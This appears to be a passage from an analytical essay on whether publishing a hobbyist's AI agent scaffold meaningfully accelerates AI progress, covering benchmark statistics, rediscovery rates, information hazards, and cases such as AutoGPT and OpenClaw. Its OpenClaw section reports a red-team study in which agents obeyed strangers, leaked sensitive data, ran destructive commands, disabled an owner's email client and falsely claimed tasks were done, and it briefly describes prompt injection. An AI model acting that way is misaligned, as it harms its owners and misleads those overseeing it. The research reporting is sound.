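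Starace's ReAct baseline was also at a disadvantage because it used a web browser instead of the other two scaffolds' search tool and had no text editor, so the 28 points reflect the tools as well as the loop. He had also switched off the models' built-in reasoning to limit costs, and a separate planning step probably helps more when a model can't reason at length before it acts. Guo and colleagues describe a trend of training models to plan and check their own work, which may reduce the benefit of prompting them to do so.

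Some of the disagreement disappears when ability and cost are considered separately. In the same runs, Vats and Golev found at most a small difference in ability but a very large one in cost. The hundredfold figure from Gundlach and colleagues is also a difference in cost, at equal accuracy. A cheaper agent matters because it lets someone with little money attempt many more tasks, but it doesn't make the model solve harder ones unless the savings are spent on something that helps it do so.

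A specialised prompt or tool can raise a model's score on one benchmark and do nothing elsewhere. ARC Prize (2026) describes a prize-winning entry in its ARC-AGI-3 competition whose best run had all the extra components switched off. The entrant had found that results on the public games predicted the official score poorly. A hobbyist who adjusts prompts on public tasks until the score rises faces the same problem.

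The effect of a scaffold also depends on the task. In software repair, much of an agent's progress is in the edited files, which the model can read again. In a puzzle game, the model's understanding of the rules exists only in its reasoning and notes, so a scaffold that discards these hurts performance much more. Vats and Golev found similar results for the three scaffolds on most kinds of programming task, but when the task was to write a program from scratch, OpenHands solved 69% and the others 38% each, with only 16 attempts per scaffold.

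None of these studies focused on dangerous tasks, which matter most when deciding whether to publish. METR warned in 2024 that dangerous abilities might be further from what OpenAI had trained its models to do, leaving more room for easy improvements. A small gain on a programming benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the gain in, say, automated fraud would also be small.

The choice of models also affects how much scaffolds seem to matter. Zhang and colleagues found that scaffolds produced 7.8 times as much variance in scores as models did, but they had picked three models with similar results on a public leaderboard and compared a bare scaffold with a full one, which makes a high ratio likely. Dan and colleagues, who compared three competent scaffolds and included one clearly weaker model, found that models accounted for nine times as much variance as scaffolds.

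Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how consistently models rank across different scaffolds. A score of 1 means that every scaffold ranks the models identically, and a score near 0 means that the ranking under one scaffold does little to predict the ranking under another. The benchmarks they studied scored from 0.15 to 0.85. Adding more tasks of the same kind would have raised these scores by at most about 0.1, because the uncertainty came from testing so few scaffolds.

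Changing the scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without improving its overall score, so a model could gain new abilities even if its average score stays the same. In the experiment by Dan and colleagues, GLM-5.3 solved 15 tasks only in mini-SWE-agent and 21 others only in Pi, although the two scores were less than a point apart. Much of this difference may be luck, since a second run in the same scaffold would also have solved a somewhat different set of tasks.

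### What four points on 500 tasks would show

The same luck affects the hobbyist's result. Suppose the plain loop solves 350 of the 500 tasks, or 70%, and the script solves 370, or 74%. Both attempted the same tasks, so the evidence lies in the tasks where their results differ. Let *b* be the number that only the script solved, *c* the number that only the loop solved and *n* the total. Then:

gain = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

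standard error ≈ √(*b* + *c*) / *n*

The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance. To calculate it, the hobbyist needs *b* and *c*, which the two scores alone don't provide, but can make a rough guess using the data from Dan and colleagues. If run-to-run variation again accounts for 65% of the variance, two runs of the same agent with this success rate would differ on about 26% of the tasks (2 × 0.65 × 0.72 × 0.28), or 131 out of 500.

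A lead of 20 tasks might therefore come from 75 tasks that only the script solved and 55 that only the loop solved. The standard error would be √130 / 500, or 2.3 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.5 to 8.5 points, so the script might add eight points or nothing. On 50 tasks the result would be almost meaningless. Vats and Golev measured a two-point difference between Goose and OpenCode with Qwen, with an interval from 12 points in OpenCode's favour to 8 in Goose's.

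Running both agents three times on every task would narrow the hobbyist's interval to roughly 1.4 to 6.6 points, if the average gain stayed at four points. That would be decent evidence of a real improvement with this model on these tasks. The extra runs would also triple the bill, and hobbyists may well publish after a single run.

Choosing among prompts adds another source of error. If the hobbyist tried ten equally good versions once each and kept the one with the highest score, that score would be about 2.5 points above the true average by luck alone. Choosing the prompt on one set of tasks and measuring the gain on another avoids this error.

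### The comparison that matters for publication

A publication can only add what its readers could not already get. Readers who want a programming agent can already download mini-SWE-agent, so a script that only beats AutoGPT from 2023 may give them nothing new. The relevant baseline is the best simple public scaffold, run with the same model and sensible settings. If a specialised scaffold for the task is also public and easy to run, the new script should beat that too.

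The settings are part of this baseline. For ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI had already built both improvements into its service and used them in its products. A script that only turned them on would have tripled Sol's score compared with the official scaffold, but would have shown no gain over a loop that followed OpenAI's advice. Gains also shouldn't be judged by the amount of code, since these two settings made more difference there than most elaborate scaffolds have made elsewhere.

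The comparison should also be at equal cost. For the price of the script's extra calls, a reader could give the plain loop a higher reasoning setting, or run it twice and keep the attempt that passes more tests. If the plain loop then also solves 370 tasks, the planning and self-criticism have added nothing beyond what readers could already get for the same money. Letting the plain loop run longer may not be enough to reach 370. Dan and colleagues found that failed runs typically produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as successful ones, so a run that keeps going is often stuck.

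Their data suggest one way the script could have a real effect. Runs in which the agent tested its work after the last edit had roughly twice the odds of success, with scaffold, programming language and run length held constant. A prompt to list faults before finishing might lead to more of these final tests. It would help less with a model that already runs them, and the association may partly arise because agents on the right track are more likely to reach a final test.

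Comparing scripts at equal cost can also reveal a capability gain that the score doesn't show, such as when a script solves no more tasks than mini-SWE-agent but does so for a tenth of the money. Current evidence supports cost savings of this size better than it supports large gains in ability over a good plain loop. Anyone relying on premise 2 should therefore publish, or at least check, the cost per solved task as well as the score.

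By this standard, premise 2 is probably true of the hobbyist's script. Anthropic's and OpenAI's products did not clearly beat simple scaffolds in METR's test, and a single run of the script on 500 tasks could not rule out that it added nothing. The premise is less certain for a script that makes an agent much cheaper, fixes a fault that public scaffolds share, or works on a kind of task that has no decent baseline yet.

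## What would have happened without the publication

Premise 3 is that, even if the hobbyist's script adds something, the same thing would soon have appeared anyway. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the hobbyist had kept the script private, so any estimate has to rely on how many other people are looking for the same finding and how often people have independently made the same discovery in the past.

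### Impact, contribution and blame

A publication's counterfactual impact is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. This can be small even when the publication makes a causal contribution. Suppose the developer of a popular agent copies the self-criticism prompt from the script, but would otherwise have written a similar one a week later. The script contributed to the agent, but publishing it only gave the agent such a prompt a week sooner.

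Blame depends on what the hobbyist knew, intended and could reasonably have expected. Someone who publishes a script hoping fraudsters will use it deserves blame even if none do, while a careful person may deserve none even if their publication turns out to make a big difference.

"Otherwise" also needs a definition. It could mean that the hobbyist never wrote the script, that they showed it only to three friends, or that they published only the score. For someone who has finished the work and is deciding what to do with it, the natural alternative to publishing is keeping everything private.

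### A model of the wait

Suppose other groups might publish the same finding, at a combined rate of *r* per month that stays constant. The chance that none of them has published after *t* months is *e*^(−*rt*), and the average wait is 1/*r* months. On average, the hobbyist's publication brings the finding forward by that much. If the finding makes the whole field progress faster by a fraction *s*, then:

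time gained ≈ *s* × (1 / *r*)

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Five groups that would each publish at a rate of 0.1 a month give *r* = 0.5 and an expected advance of two months. The actual wait could be quite different, with an even chance that somebody publishes within six weeks and a 5% chance that nobody does within six months. If the finding speeds up the field by 0.1%, having it sixty days earlier puts the field 0.06 days ahead, or about 86 minutes. Once another group publishes, the field progresses at the same speed as it would have without the hobbyist, but it keeps that lead.

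Even 0.1% is a high estimate of how much a sixty-line script would speed up the field. The script might have to make one developer in a hundred work 10% faster to have that effect.

If nobody else is looking, *r* is zero and the formula gives an infinite wait. In practice, findings about scaffolds go out of date, as when developers train models to do what a prompt used to make them do. If the finding is useful for *L* months, the expected advance becomes:

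(1 − *e*^(−*rL*)) / *r*

This approaches *L* as *r* approaches zero. If the useful life is one year and nobody else is looking, the 0.1% speed-up gains almost nine hours. If five groups are looking, the one-year limit makes almost no difference, because one of them would nearly always publish within the year.

The result changes more if the finding opens a new line of work. Its immediate effect may be tiny, but other people build on it, and all the work that grows out of it may eventually speed up the field by a fraction *S*. If that line of work starts earlier by some period, the field gains *S* times that period, however slowly the line develops.

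| Illustrative case | Combined rate per month | Expected advance | Speed-up | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five groups looking | 0.5 | 2 months | 0.1% | 86 minutes |
| Nobody looking, useful for a year | 0 | 12 months | 0.1% | almost 9 hours |
| New line of work, five groups looking | 0.5 | 2 months | 5% eventually | 3 days |
| New line of work, one group looking | 0.1 | 10 months | 5% eventually | 15 days |

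The hobbyist won't know *r*, and using a best guess for it makes the wait look too short. Suppose it is equally likely that five groups are working on the problem, with a combined rate of 0.5 a month, or that one half-interested group is, with a rate of 0.05. Using the average rate, 0.275, gives a wait of under four months. But the expected wait is eleven months, the average of two months in the first case and twenty in the second. Most of the expected impact comes from the case in which hardly anyone else is working on the problem.

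Waiting to see whether someone else publishes gives some evidence about how many groups are looking. If nobody publishes within two months, the chance that five groups were looking falls from 50% to 29%, and the expected further wait rises from eleven months to about fifteen. If nobody has published after a year, a hobbyist who thought someone was bound to do so soon should be less sure of it.

The model also assumes that the groups work independently, but the same event often prompts them all to start. The release of a new AI model may lead a dozen people to try the same trick in the same week, and if the trick depends on an AI model that doesn't exist yet, they all have to wait.

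### How often separate people make the same discovery

The best-known argument for premise 3 in science generally comes from the sociologist Robert Merton. In 1961 he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", meaning discoveries that several people make independently (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a University of Turku blog post). One of his examples is close to a test of non-publication. Many of the physicist Henry Cavendish's discoveries were still unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again.

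Two years later, Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, qualified the claim. He wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody has identified well because historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed. If a funding body cut the number of people working on a problem, the discovery might no longer be inevitable, at least for some time.

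Merton also held that repeated discoveries can be useful. A published finding can go unnoticed until someone else publishes it again, so a finding that is discovered repeatedly has a better chance of entering general use. A hobbyist who publishes a known idea could therefore still have an impact if the earlier publication was ignored.

Famous examples, such as Newton and Leibniz both inventing calculus, show that independent discovery happens but not how common it is. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that tried to measure this. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% had been beaten to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% had been beaten on their current project. Assuming that the average project was half finished, Clancy puts the risk per project at about 2.5%. The rate for American patents is much lower, at about 0.02% of successful applications,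 even if every formal dispute over who invented something first is counted as independent invention.

Clancy then converts the academic figures into a chance of later rediscovery. If the chance that somebody else publishes an idea is 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will have done so after twenty years. At 10% a year, this falls to 12%. For the five groups in the illustrative case, the yearly chance would be more than 99%, so the 86 minutes depend on a field far more crowded than the academic ones.

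The most precise data come from structural biology, where researchers work out the shapes of proteins. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) used a database in which teams deposit a finished structure some months before it becomes public. This let them identify 1,611 races, involving about 5% of all projects, in which a second team had finished the same structure before the first team's result was released. These races come close to showing what would have happened without the first team's publication, because the second team had the same result ready to publish.

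Hill and Stein put the chance of losing such a race at about 3%, but that covers only the time between deposit and release, usually two to six months. If the average is four months, 3% corresponds to roughly 9% a year, or an average wait of eleven years for a rediscovery, rather than the several decades that 3% a year would imply. The figure also leaves out teams that gave up before depositing anything, so the true rate of rediscovery may be higher still.

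Researchers are poor judges of their risk of being scooped. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who on average guessed a 27% chance of being scooped between submission and publication, nine times what the data showed. The biologists feared competitors and may have imagined more of them than there were. A hobbyist who is reassured by the thought that someone else would publish the same experiment may be making the same mistake.

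War and politics have sometimes kept researchers from reading each other's work, which gives a rough test of what happens without publication. Clancy describes how the First World War delayed the delivery of enemy journals by more than a year, and how the two sides' research topics drifted apart during the war. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for twenty years and asked everyone in America who might know the answer, but it was Soviet mathematicians who had already done a lot of work on such problems. However, the total output of mathematics papers changed little when the Soviet Union collapsed and its work became available, so perhaps the most important results had already crossed the border or been found independently on both sides.

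### Important ideas and unexpected ones

These averages combine ideas that many people are looking for with ideas that almost nobody is. In structural biology, the most popular group of similar proteins received almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy concludes that many people could discover the main results of science, but few could discover the details. Discoveries whose importance becomes clear only afterwards are the least likely to be made by someone else, because few people work on them beforehand.

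*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) supports the view that breakthroughs usually have alternatives. The study took 12,564 highly cited papers that had each largely replaced an earlier work in later citations, and grouped them by the work they replaced. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, for instance, both reformulated Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems in the 1930s. A few earlier works had far more successors than the rest. This is a loose measure of rediscovery, since two papers can replace the same work years apart and with different findings. But the uneven group sizes suggest that *r* varies enormously between ideas, so an average rate is a poor guide to any particular script.

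Stricter checks reduce the count of simultaneous discoveries. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) used citation patterns to find 18,417 possible cases. It examined 80 highly cited papers among them and confirmed 64, but in 30 of those the same researchers had spread one finding over several papers, which left 34 independent discoveries.

*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026) applied a related method to 36,113 submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, and found that simultaneous discoveries were about ten times rarer than in physics. This could count against premise 3, but it may also be because AI researchers post their work online before review and ideas spread within months. Someone who would have found the same thing a few months later reads about it first and moves on, so there is no second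 paper to count. Simultaneous publications could therefore be rare even if someone else would often have made the same discovery soon after.

*More of the same?* (2026) found that a growing share of papers in several fields, including machine learning, contain passages resembling earlier papers. In a sample of 176 matched pairs checked by hand, the later paper cited the earlier one only about 7% of the time. Unacknowledged repetition seems to be increasing, but it could result from copying, shared phrasing or a common source as easily as from independent discovery.

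Huang's results do support Clancy's warning about unexpected ideas. Reviewers' scores had almost no correlation with a measure of how far a paper later redirected research. If expert reviewers can't tell which submissions will matter, other researchers can't know which ideas to race towards, and a hobbyist is unlikely to know either.

### What the rates suggest for agents

Without publication, someone else would probably reach the same result sooner for agents than for proteins, because an experiment with prompts can take an afternoon, thousands of people are trying them, and public benchmarks give them the same target. A programmer could recreate the hobbyist's script in an evening with some money for model calls, while a structural biologist may need years and an expensive laboratory to catch up with a rival.

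People soon rediscovered the idea of step-by-step prompting, but if someone had published careful measurements in August 2020, proof that it worked might have come well over a year earlier.

Likewise, keeping the hobbyist's code private would delay others very little. The four-point score might take longer to appear elsewhere, because someone else would have to test the same two additions together and think the result worth publishing. But a finding that few people look for usually has a small effect too, so the longer delay and the smaller effect tend to offset each other in the formula. The exception is a result that looks minor but leads to a new line of work.

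Other people may take longer to publish a failed experiment than any other kind of result. People who try a prompt that doesn't work often don't report it, so others try it again. If a hobbyist publishes twenty failures along with one success, the failures could save other developers more time than the success, and nobody else might ever have published them.

### Johan Land's ARC-AGI-2 system

The evidence is mixed on whether one recent publication was quickly superseded, although it can look as if it was. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that an independent researcher built over several months, using AI tools to help design and write it. ARC-AGI-2 is a benchmark of visual puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new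 grid.

Land's system calls models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic without retraining them. For each puzzle, it produces up to 29 candidate answers, some from a text version of the puzzle, some from a picture of it, and some from programs the models write. GPT-5.2 then reads the candidates with their full reasoning in three further calls, choosing the two best each time. The system adds up the choices and submits two answers. Land designed this step for the hardest puzzles, where the most common answer is often wrong. On the public puzzles, the system solved seven more test grids than it would have with a majority vote.

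Land submitted the system on 15 December 2025, and ARC Prize announced the result on 3 February 2026. The system scored 72.9% at about $39 per puzzle, while GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% and a system that the company Poetiq built on Gemini 3 Pro scored 54.0%. On 12 February, Google reported 84.6% for a new version of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode in which its model reasons for longer. An earlier preview of Deep Think had scored 45.1%.

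Land's system had the top score for nine days after the announcement. A reasonable estimate is that it brought forward the date when any AI system could solve about 73% of these puzzles by nine days, or by about two months counting from its submission. Google had presumably done most of its work before the announcement, so it would have passed that score without Land.

Deep Think's score doesn't show whether Google used pictures, candidate programs or anything like Land's judging step, because a better model can score higher without them. Land expects the method that combines these elements to raise the scores of stronger models too, though by less as the models improve, and regards it as the paper's main contribution. If Land is right, the relevant wait lasts until somebody else combines these elements and publishes the result, and a higher score from Google is no evidence that anyone has.

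Other evidence suggests this wait would have been fairly short. Land describes the system as combining three existing trends: searching over many candidate answers, using tools and programs in reasoning, and having models judge other models' output. Poetiq's entry shows that at least one other team was building scaffolds for the same benchmark. But a laboratory has little reason to publish a system that relies on its competitors' models, so rediscovering this one would have been left mostly to independent researchers and small companies.

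Land also released the full code, more than seven million lines of records from the public run, and a list of what had failed. Templates that told the models how to reason made the candidates less varied and lowered the score, as did having the models revise their answers repeatedly. Someone else might have reassembled the system within months, but the records and the list of failures would probably have taken longer to appear, if they appeared at all.

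### Systems that design their own scaffolds

AI systems can now find better scaffolds too. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024) has a language model write new agents as code, tests each one on a benchmark, and shows the model an archive of the results before it writes the next. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) applies the idea to a coding agent that edits its own program. Its developers reported that it raised its score on SWE-bench tasks from 20% to 50% with the underlying model unchanged. Meta-Harness (2026) gives a coding agent the source code, scores and detailed run records of all earlier attempts, so that it can work out why a scaffold failed before proposing a better one.

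In the model of the wait, an automated search system counts as another group with its own rate. If the five groups have a combined rate of 0.5 a month and automated searches add 1 a month, the expected advance falls from two months to twenty days, and the gain in the first illustrative case falls from 86 minutes to 29. The Darwin Gödel Machine's improvements included a form of peer review for its own solutions, which is close to the hobbyist's self-criticism step.

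These searches can shorten the wait only so much. They need a score to optimize, so they suit benchmark tasks better than work that is hard to grade. They also cost money, and a company that runs one may keep the result private. Its engineers would then learn of the finding earlier than hobbyists, and *r* would differ between the two groups. The searches also draw on published work. ADAS begins with an archive of published designs, and the models that propose changes were trained on much of the literature. A published script can therefore help the systems that would otherwise have made it redundant.

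### When everyone can say that someone else would have done it

Everyone can appeal to Premise 3. If each of the five groups in the model publishes because the other four would have done so anyway, each can truthfully say that it made little difference, yet the finding still appears because of what they did. If the hobbyist and all five groups had kept quiet, the finding would not have appeared during its useful year. Together, they bring progress forward by almost nine hours, although the hobbyist's publication accounts for only 86 minutes.

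The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed this pattern in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one example, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made the victim worse off, since he would have died anyway, yet it seems absurd that neither did wrong. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference by itself.

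Another of Parfit's examples concerns effects too small to notice. A thousand torturers each press a button once for each of a thousand victims. Each press increases a victim's pain imperceptibly, but together the presses cause agony. He held that all the torturers act wrongly. Similarly, nobody could detect a gain of 86 minutes, but if people published one such finding every day for a year, and the effects simply added up, the total would be about 22 days.

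Parfit's argument applies only when the combined effect of people's actions is harmful, as when the two shooters together kill someone, so it doesn't show that publishing is wrong. Whether several people do any combined harm by publishing an agent technique depends on the effects of acceleration, which premise 4 covers.

The argument also doesn't apply to everyone who does something similar. Parfit defined a harmful group as the smallest set of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, so a bystander who fires into the ground is not one of the killers. If the hobbyist's script adds nothing to what readers can get from mini-SWE-agent, publishing it isn't part of any set of actions that speeds up the field. Premise 2 can therefore still be a defense for someone when premise 3 is not.

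A harder question is what the hobbyist should do if the others will publish regardless. People who judge an act by its own consequences will say that holding back gains 86 minutes and gives up whatever good the publication would have done. On Parfit's view, a hobbyist who publishes would still be taking part in a joint harm, if the publications together do harm. The two sides disagree less if the hobbyist isn't sure the others will publish. The other groups might lose interest, just as one of the shooters might miss. The model's expected wait already includes that possibility, so the calculated impact of publishing is small, whereas "someone else would have done it" implies no impact.

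Some people in AI safety go further and argue that the size of a publication's effect hardly matters. They ask whether the publication helps people build powerful AI more than it helps people make AI safe. If it does, they think a small effect doesn't justify publishing it, because the overall danger consists of many small effects and each person controls only a few of them. Some people who hold this view conclude that nearly all ideas about AI should stay private among trusted researchers.

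This is a sound answer to anyone who treats a small harm as no harm. It is less convincing as a reason to ignore size, because most publications have both good and bad effects, and whether the good outweighs the bad depends on how large each is. A script that speeds the field up by an hour and teaches two hundred students how agents fail may do more good than harm, but nobody can tell without estimating both effects.

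Critics add that secrecy would hurt safety research more than the rest of the field. Suppose ten times as many people work on making AI more capable as on making it safe, and both groups are equally able. Even if all the safety researchers moved to capabilities work, they would add only about a tenth to that effort, whereas secrecy might halve the pace of safety research. These numbers are rough, and the argument supports publishing by safety researchers better than publishing by the hobbyist, whose script was not meant to make anything safer. The hobbyist needs some other benefit to weigh against the 86 minutes, such as what readers would learn from the transcripts.

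## Information hazards and the attention a publication draws

The first three premises of the usual reply treat a publication only as a source of knowledge, but publishing also changes what people choose to try. A developer may have known for years that an agent can criticise its own work, yet try it only after a script that does so reaches the top of a news site. Premise 1 was already true of that developer, but the publication still changed what they did.

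### Four hazards in a sixty-line script

The usual term for this kind of risk, "information hazard", comes from the philosopher Bostrom (2011). *Information Hazards* defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or could spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper catalogues these hazards but does not assess how common the harms are or how they compare with the benefits of openness, so calling a script an information hazard is not yet a reason to keep it private.

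A data hazard is information whose details are dangerous, and Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a nuclear weapon. Sixty lines of code that run commands and prompt a model for a plan contain nothing comparable. The transcripts need more care because they record whatever the agent did. If the hobbyist tested the agent on real software, a transcript could contain a working way to break into that software.

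An idea can be hazardous even without details, because a well-prepared reader can fill them in. Bostrom's example is the idea of making a bomb from nuclear fission, and he adds that demonstrating that something is possible can make others more likely to attempt it. Published surveys of agents already describe planning and self-criticism, so the script adds almost no idea hazard. Its score is only a weak demonstration that these methods work, since the four-point gain could be luck.

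An attention hazard exists even when the idea is already public. People who want to do harm have more methods to choose from than they can investigate, so drawing attention to an especially effective one saves them much of the search. Bostrom considered it a mistake to assume that discussing a public idea can do no further harm. Notes from Nonlinear, an incubator for projects meant to benefit the long-term future, give the example of poisoned capsules of the painkiller Tylenol. Such poisonings had long been feasible, but cases came all at once after the method received publicity.

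People with no bad intentions save time in the same way. Suppose a developer has a list of forty well-known tricks, and exactly one would help. If each takes an afternoon to test, finding the useful one in random order takes 20.5 afternoons on average. A publication that correctly identifies it reduces this to one, even though all forty tricks were already public. The hobbyist's score would save much less time because it comes from a single run. A sensible developer would move self-criticism up the list but still have to test it. If the gain was luck, developers who believe the result will each waste an afternoon on it.

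Bostrom's template hazard covers what people pick up by imitation, such as a rival firm's way of organising itself or a bad role model's habits. Scripts spread this way too, since many readers copy them whole, including the parts they don't understand. If the hobbyist's version runs every command on the user's own computer without asking, most copies will do the same. Of the four hazards, this is probably the most likely to do real damage here, though the damage would be deleted files and stolen passwords rather than faster AI progress. It is also the easiest to reduce, since running commands in a sealed-off copy of the machine by default takes only a few extra lines of code.

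Secrecy can also attract attention. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. An adversary who notices an attempt to hide something may infer that it is valuable. A hobbyist who announces that a technique is too dangerous to share could therefore lead more people to look for it than publishing the script would have. Saying nothing avoids this, and Nonlinear's notes similarly say that a backlash is unlikely when there was never anything public to suppress.

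### "Infohazard" or "exfohazard"

On AI safety forums, people usually shorten Bostrom's term to "infohazard", and they disagree about what it should cover. The essay *Don't use infohazard for collectively destructive info* proposes keeping the word for information that a person would rather not hear, such as the ending of a novel they are halfway through. That would exclude a cheap way to make nuclear weapons from household materials. An individual could benefit from knowing it, by using or selling it, but society would be better off if nobody knew it than if everybody did.

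The essay's author thought "infohazard" had acquired strange and mystical connotations, and worried about attaching them to information that is dangerous in an ordinary way. The author liked "malinfo" and "sociohazard", then preferred a reader's suggestion, "outfohazard", and settled on "exfohazard". Someone replied defending Bostrom's broader meaning because people in biodefence already use it, and would have preferred a new word, "cognitohazard", for information that harms the person who learns it. Some forum writers have still adopted "exfohazard". *publishing alignment research and exfohazards* opens with its author correcting "infohazard" to "exfohazard".

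The distinction helps show when a warning will work. A spoiler warning works because readers don't want to know the ending, but no warning will deter a person who wants a better agent. The hobbyist's script isn't an infohazard in the essay's narrow sense, because it doesn't harm the people who read it. It could still be an exfohazard if its spread endangers other people. Bostrom's definition covers both.

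The newer term can be applied as broadly as the old one. Leake (2024), in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, described basically all ideas and research about AI as potentially exfohazardous, a claim that depends heavily on the word "potentially". One of the guides that Nonlinear summarises recommends asking first how large an effect the information could have, and then, only if the effect could be large, how many people already have it. By that test a hobbyist can stop at the first question because the effect would be small, unless a small script can attract attention out of proportion to the ability it adds, as two did in the spring of 2023.

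### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

According to Belcic's *What is AutoGPT?*, an IBM explainer, AutoGPT was released on 30 March 2023. Its creator, Toran Bruce Richards, had founded a small games and software company. A user gave the program a goal, and it used OpenAI's models to split the goal into smaller tasks and work through them with little further prompting.

Very little of this was new, since the ReAct paper had described the loop more than five months earlier. But GPT-4 was only about two weeks old, and AutoGPT let people run it unattended. An archived copy of the project's GitHub page from 14 April shows about 49,000 stars and 110 contributors. Silen Naihin, an engineer on the project, later called it the fastest repository to reach 100,000 stars, according to AI Engineer (2023), the organiser of a conference where the team spoke.

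BabyAGI's creator, Yohei Nakajima, told Fortune (2023) that he was primarily an investor, not a software developer, and new to GitHub. He had seen people using ChatGPT as a business partner and tried to automate a whole company with GPT-4. He posted about the prototype on Twitter, where a friend named it "babyAGI", and only then realised that it would work better as a general agent for carrying out tasks. The script was about 140 lines long and kept a list of tasks, prioritised them and carried them out in a loop.

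Neither AutoGPT nor BabyAGI worked very well. AutoGPT did worse than METR's plain loop. Gizmodo's *BabyAGI is the little infant that could* reported that BabyAGI had limited abilities beyond making lists, though some users had gotten it to write working code with a lot of guidance.

AutoGPT still attracted investment. Redpoint's *AutoGPT*, a page on the venture capital firm's site, records a seed investment in 2023, and published accounts put the whole round at $12 million. AI Engineer's *The Future of Work* (2023), a summary of the AutoGPT team's talk, lists prompt injection as a security risk. In this attack, somebody plants instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. Any agent that reads untrusted text has this weakness, so AutoGPT didn't create it, but its popularity exposed many more people to it.

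It is harder to establish how much of this the two publications caused. The clearest trace is a single coding agent, announced on 8 April 2023 by a developer who had built it that night with his brother, "inspired by" Nakajima. Its user writes the tests, and the agent runs in a loop until the program passes them. Without BabyAGI, the brothers presumably would not have built it that night. *BabyAGI (Original 2023)*, a teaching page, claims much more influence for the script, crediting it with teaching thousands of developers the pattern and influencing later agent libraries and early examples for OpenAI's Assistants service. Many developers probably did learn from it. But Dai's comparison of three later agents showed that similar designs don't reveal who learned from whom, and a task list and a loop in a later library could equally have come from LangChain, the ReAct paper or AutoGPT.

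The timing also counts against giving either program too much credit. Two people with no obvious connection released similar agents within weeks of GPT-4 and of each other, which suggests that the new model prompted both. If Richards had kept AutoGPT private, BabyAGI and later agents would probably have received some of its stars. Naihin linked AutoGPT's popularity with growing interest in agents among the large technology companies, but those companies had the same new models to experiment with. OpenAI released a ready-made service for building agents later that year, and may well have done so without any hobbyist's help.

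The attention may even have delayed some developers, who spent that spring trying to make AutoGPT run a business, which the models of the time couldn't do, instead of working on something else. But when better models arrived, many developers were ready with a shared interest, new investment and a list of known failures. A fair guess is that the two releases together brought forward broad interest in agents by weeks or a few months, and that either one alone did much less.

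### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own devices. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a framework that connects a model of the user's choice to messaging services, lasting memory, tools and a scheduler. The agent's memory and instructions are ordinary text files that it can edit. By default, the program prompts the agent every thirty minutes to go through a checklist and deal with anything that needs attention.

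OpenClaw combined these existing parts in a form that people could use from a chat application. Shapira and colleagues report that Moltbook, a discussion site restricted to AI agents, had 2.6 million registered agents within its first weeks. One person can register many agents, so this isn't a count of users, but it suggests how quickly a convenient package can spread.

Twenty researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to break six OpenClaw agents that had their own email accounts and access to the command line. They found at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands, and in several cases reported finishing a task when they had not. One agent disabled its owner's email client after a stranger asked it to protect a secret. The agents took much less initiative than their schedulers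 allowed. They usually asked for instructions, even when an owner had told them to act independently, and most needed human help to get their tools working.

In a later version of the study, Shapira and colleagues add that their setup did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, under which these agents are not meant for several users at once. The researchers also chose to give the agents unrestricted command-line access. The study therefore shows what can happen when people use a popular package in ways its makers advised against, but it does not estimate how often they do. With so many agents in use, though, even a small share of careless owners would be a large number of people.

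OpenClaw is an example of harm without much capability gain. The agents in the study ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus and Kimi K2.5, and a competent programmer could have connected either model to an email account without OpenClaw. The package gave this ability to people who could not have built it themselves and were also less likely to recognise an unsafe setting. Premise 2 can be true of such a publication and still offer little reassurance, because the harm depends on how many people use the software and how unsafe its default settings are.

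Popularity also brings scrutiny. Researchers chose to attack OpenClaw because people were using it, and its users benefit from the published list of failures. In February 2026, the American standards agency NIST announced an initiative on AI agents whose priorities include identity, authorisation and security. It is unclear whether OpenClaw affected the timing, but a popular agent with visible faults makes such work easier to justify.

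### The agents nobody noticed

AutoGPT, BabyAGI and OpenClaw come up in this discussion only because they became famous, so they are poor evidence of what usually happens to a published agent. Nonlinear's notes quote a complaint about the same problem in research on censorship: "we can see the numerator, but not the denominator". The complaint is that writers who argue that suppressing information makes it spread rely on the same ten or so examples, because successful suppression leaves nothing to write about.

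Published agents can be at least partly counted, including those that drew little attention. *Numberwang*, a 2024–25 experiment on whether language models can do science, came with public code. Almost a year after the *numberwang-pilot* repository was created, its entry in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, showed two stars and no forks, which are copies developers make to build on a project. Thousands of other agents on GitHub have presumably drawn no more attention.

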